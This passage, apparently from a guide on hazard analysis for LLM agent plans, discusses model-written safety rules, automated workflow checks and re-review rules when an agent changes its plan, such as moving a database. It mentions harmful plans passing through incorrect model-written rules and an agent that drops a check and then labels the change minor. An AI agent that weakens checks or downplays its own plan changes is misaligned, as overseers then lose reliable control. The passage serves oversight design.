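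Models can also write incorrect rules for judging a plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports tests of RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes safety rules and software checks a robot's plan against them. Every harmful plan that passed did so because the model had written an incorrect rule. More checks don't help if they all use the same faulty rules, so a person should at least approve the list of outcomes that the plan must avoid.

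The third option is to **review the templates**, which are standard plans that the agent fills in with names and values. Software can do part of this work. Chen and colleagues built a program that checks fixed agent workflows before use. It looks for faults such as a confirmation request at the wrong point, or a step that reads shared data before another step has written it. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It took 0.7 seconds per workflow and also found 36 previously unknown faults in workflows already in use.

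These are good results for a check that takes so little effort, but Chen and colleagues counted only faults visible in the workflow's design. A reviewer of a template can't foresee that the agent will later fill in "old database" with the name of the new one, so software has to compare the values with a list of permitted objects on every run. Templates are also of little use for unfamiliar tasks. *ARGOS* (2026) similarly criticises automated hazard analysis of robots for starting from a fixed list of functions when open-ended instructions keep creating new behaviour.

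For a common task like moving a database, reviewing a template seems most worthwhile, because a team has time to apply all ten guide words once. Screening suits plans that an agent writes for a single use. A model can suggest deviations in either case, but it shouldn't be the only reviewer of an irreversible step.

### When the agent changes its plan

Chemical companies review changes to their plants before making them, and Bridges and Clark say that their methods apply to these reviews too. An agent makes changes far more often, so a company needs a rule for which ones matter. As mentioned earlier, the agent should stop for a new review if it changes an object, limit, stop condition or hold point, or if it adds a destructive step or moves one earlier. The reviewer should also repeat the analysis when a change does any of the following:

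- gives the agent a different environment or level of access
- removes a check, or changes who makes it
- alters something that a later step relies on

The reviewer doesn't have to start again from step 1. The table shows how far some changes to the database plan would reach.

| Agent's change | What to review again |
|---|---|
| Reads two log files in the opposite order | Nothing |
| Copies the last changes in batches instead of all at once | Step 4, especially "part of" and "repeated", and the comparison in step 5 |
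| Moves the data to a different new server | Every step that names the new server, and the agent's permissions |
| Opens the backup file in 8.2 but no longer reads its contents | Steps 8.2 and 8.3 |
| Deletes the old database after one day instead of a week | Step 8, before the agent continues |

These effects are much easier to trace if the worksheet records which steps each entry depends on. Guiochet's tables refer to numbered hazards, recommendations and parts of the diagrams, which made the tables easy to update when the robots' designs changed.

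Software should compare the new version of the plan with the approved one to decide whether a change needs review. If the agent decides, the misunderstanding that led it to drop a check may also lead it to call the change minor.

Returning to an earlier state may also need review. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes recovering from failures by returning to a saved working state and rerunning the affected steps. This restores the agent's own data, but it doesn't reverse emails or payments already sent. Before the agent reruns the steps, the reviewer should apply the guide word "repeated" to anything that left the system and "stale information" to anything the agent learned before the failure.

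Frequent changes could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose an agent revises its plan 20 times an hour, and one revision in ten affects three important steps. At 8.6 minutes a step, the team would spend 52 minutes of every hour on reviews, and would probably start approving changes automatically. The company would do better to settle the dangerous steps in advance and have the software block any change to them until the agent has stopped and left the system in a safe state.
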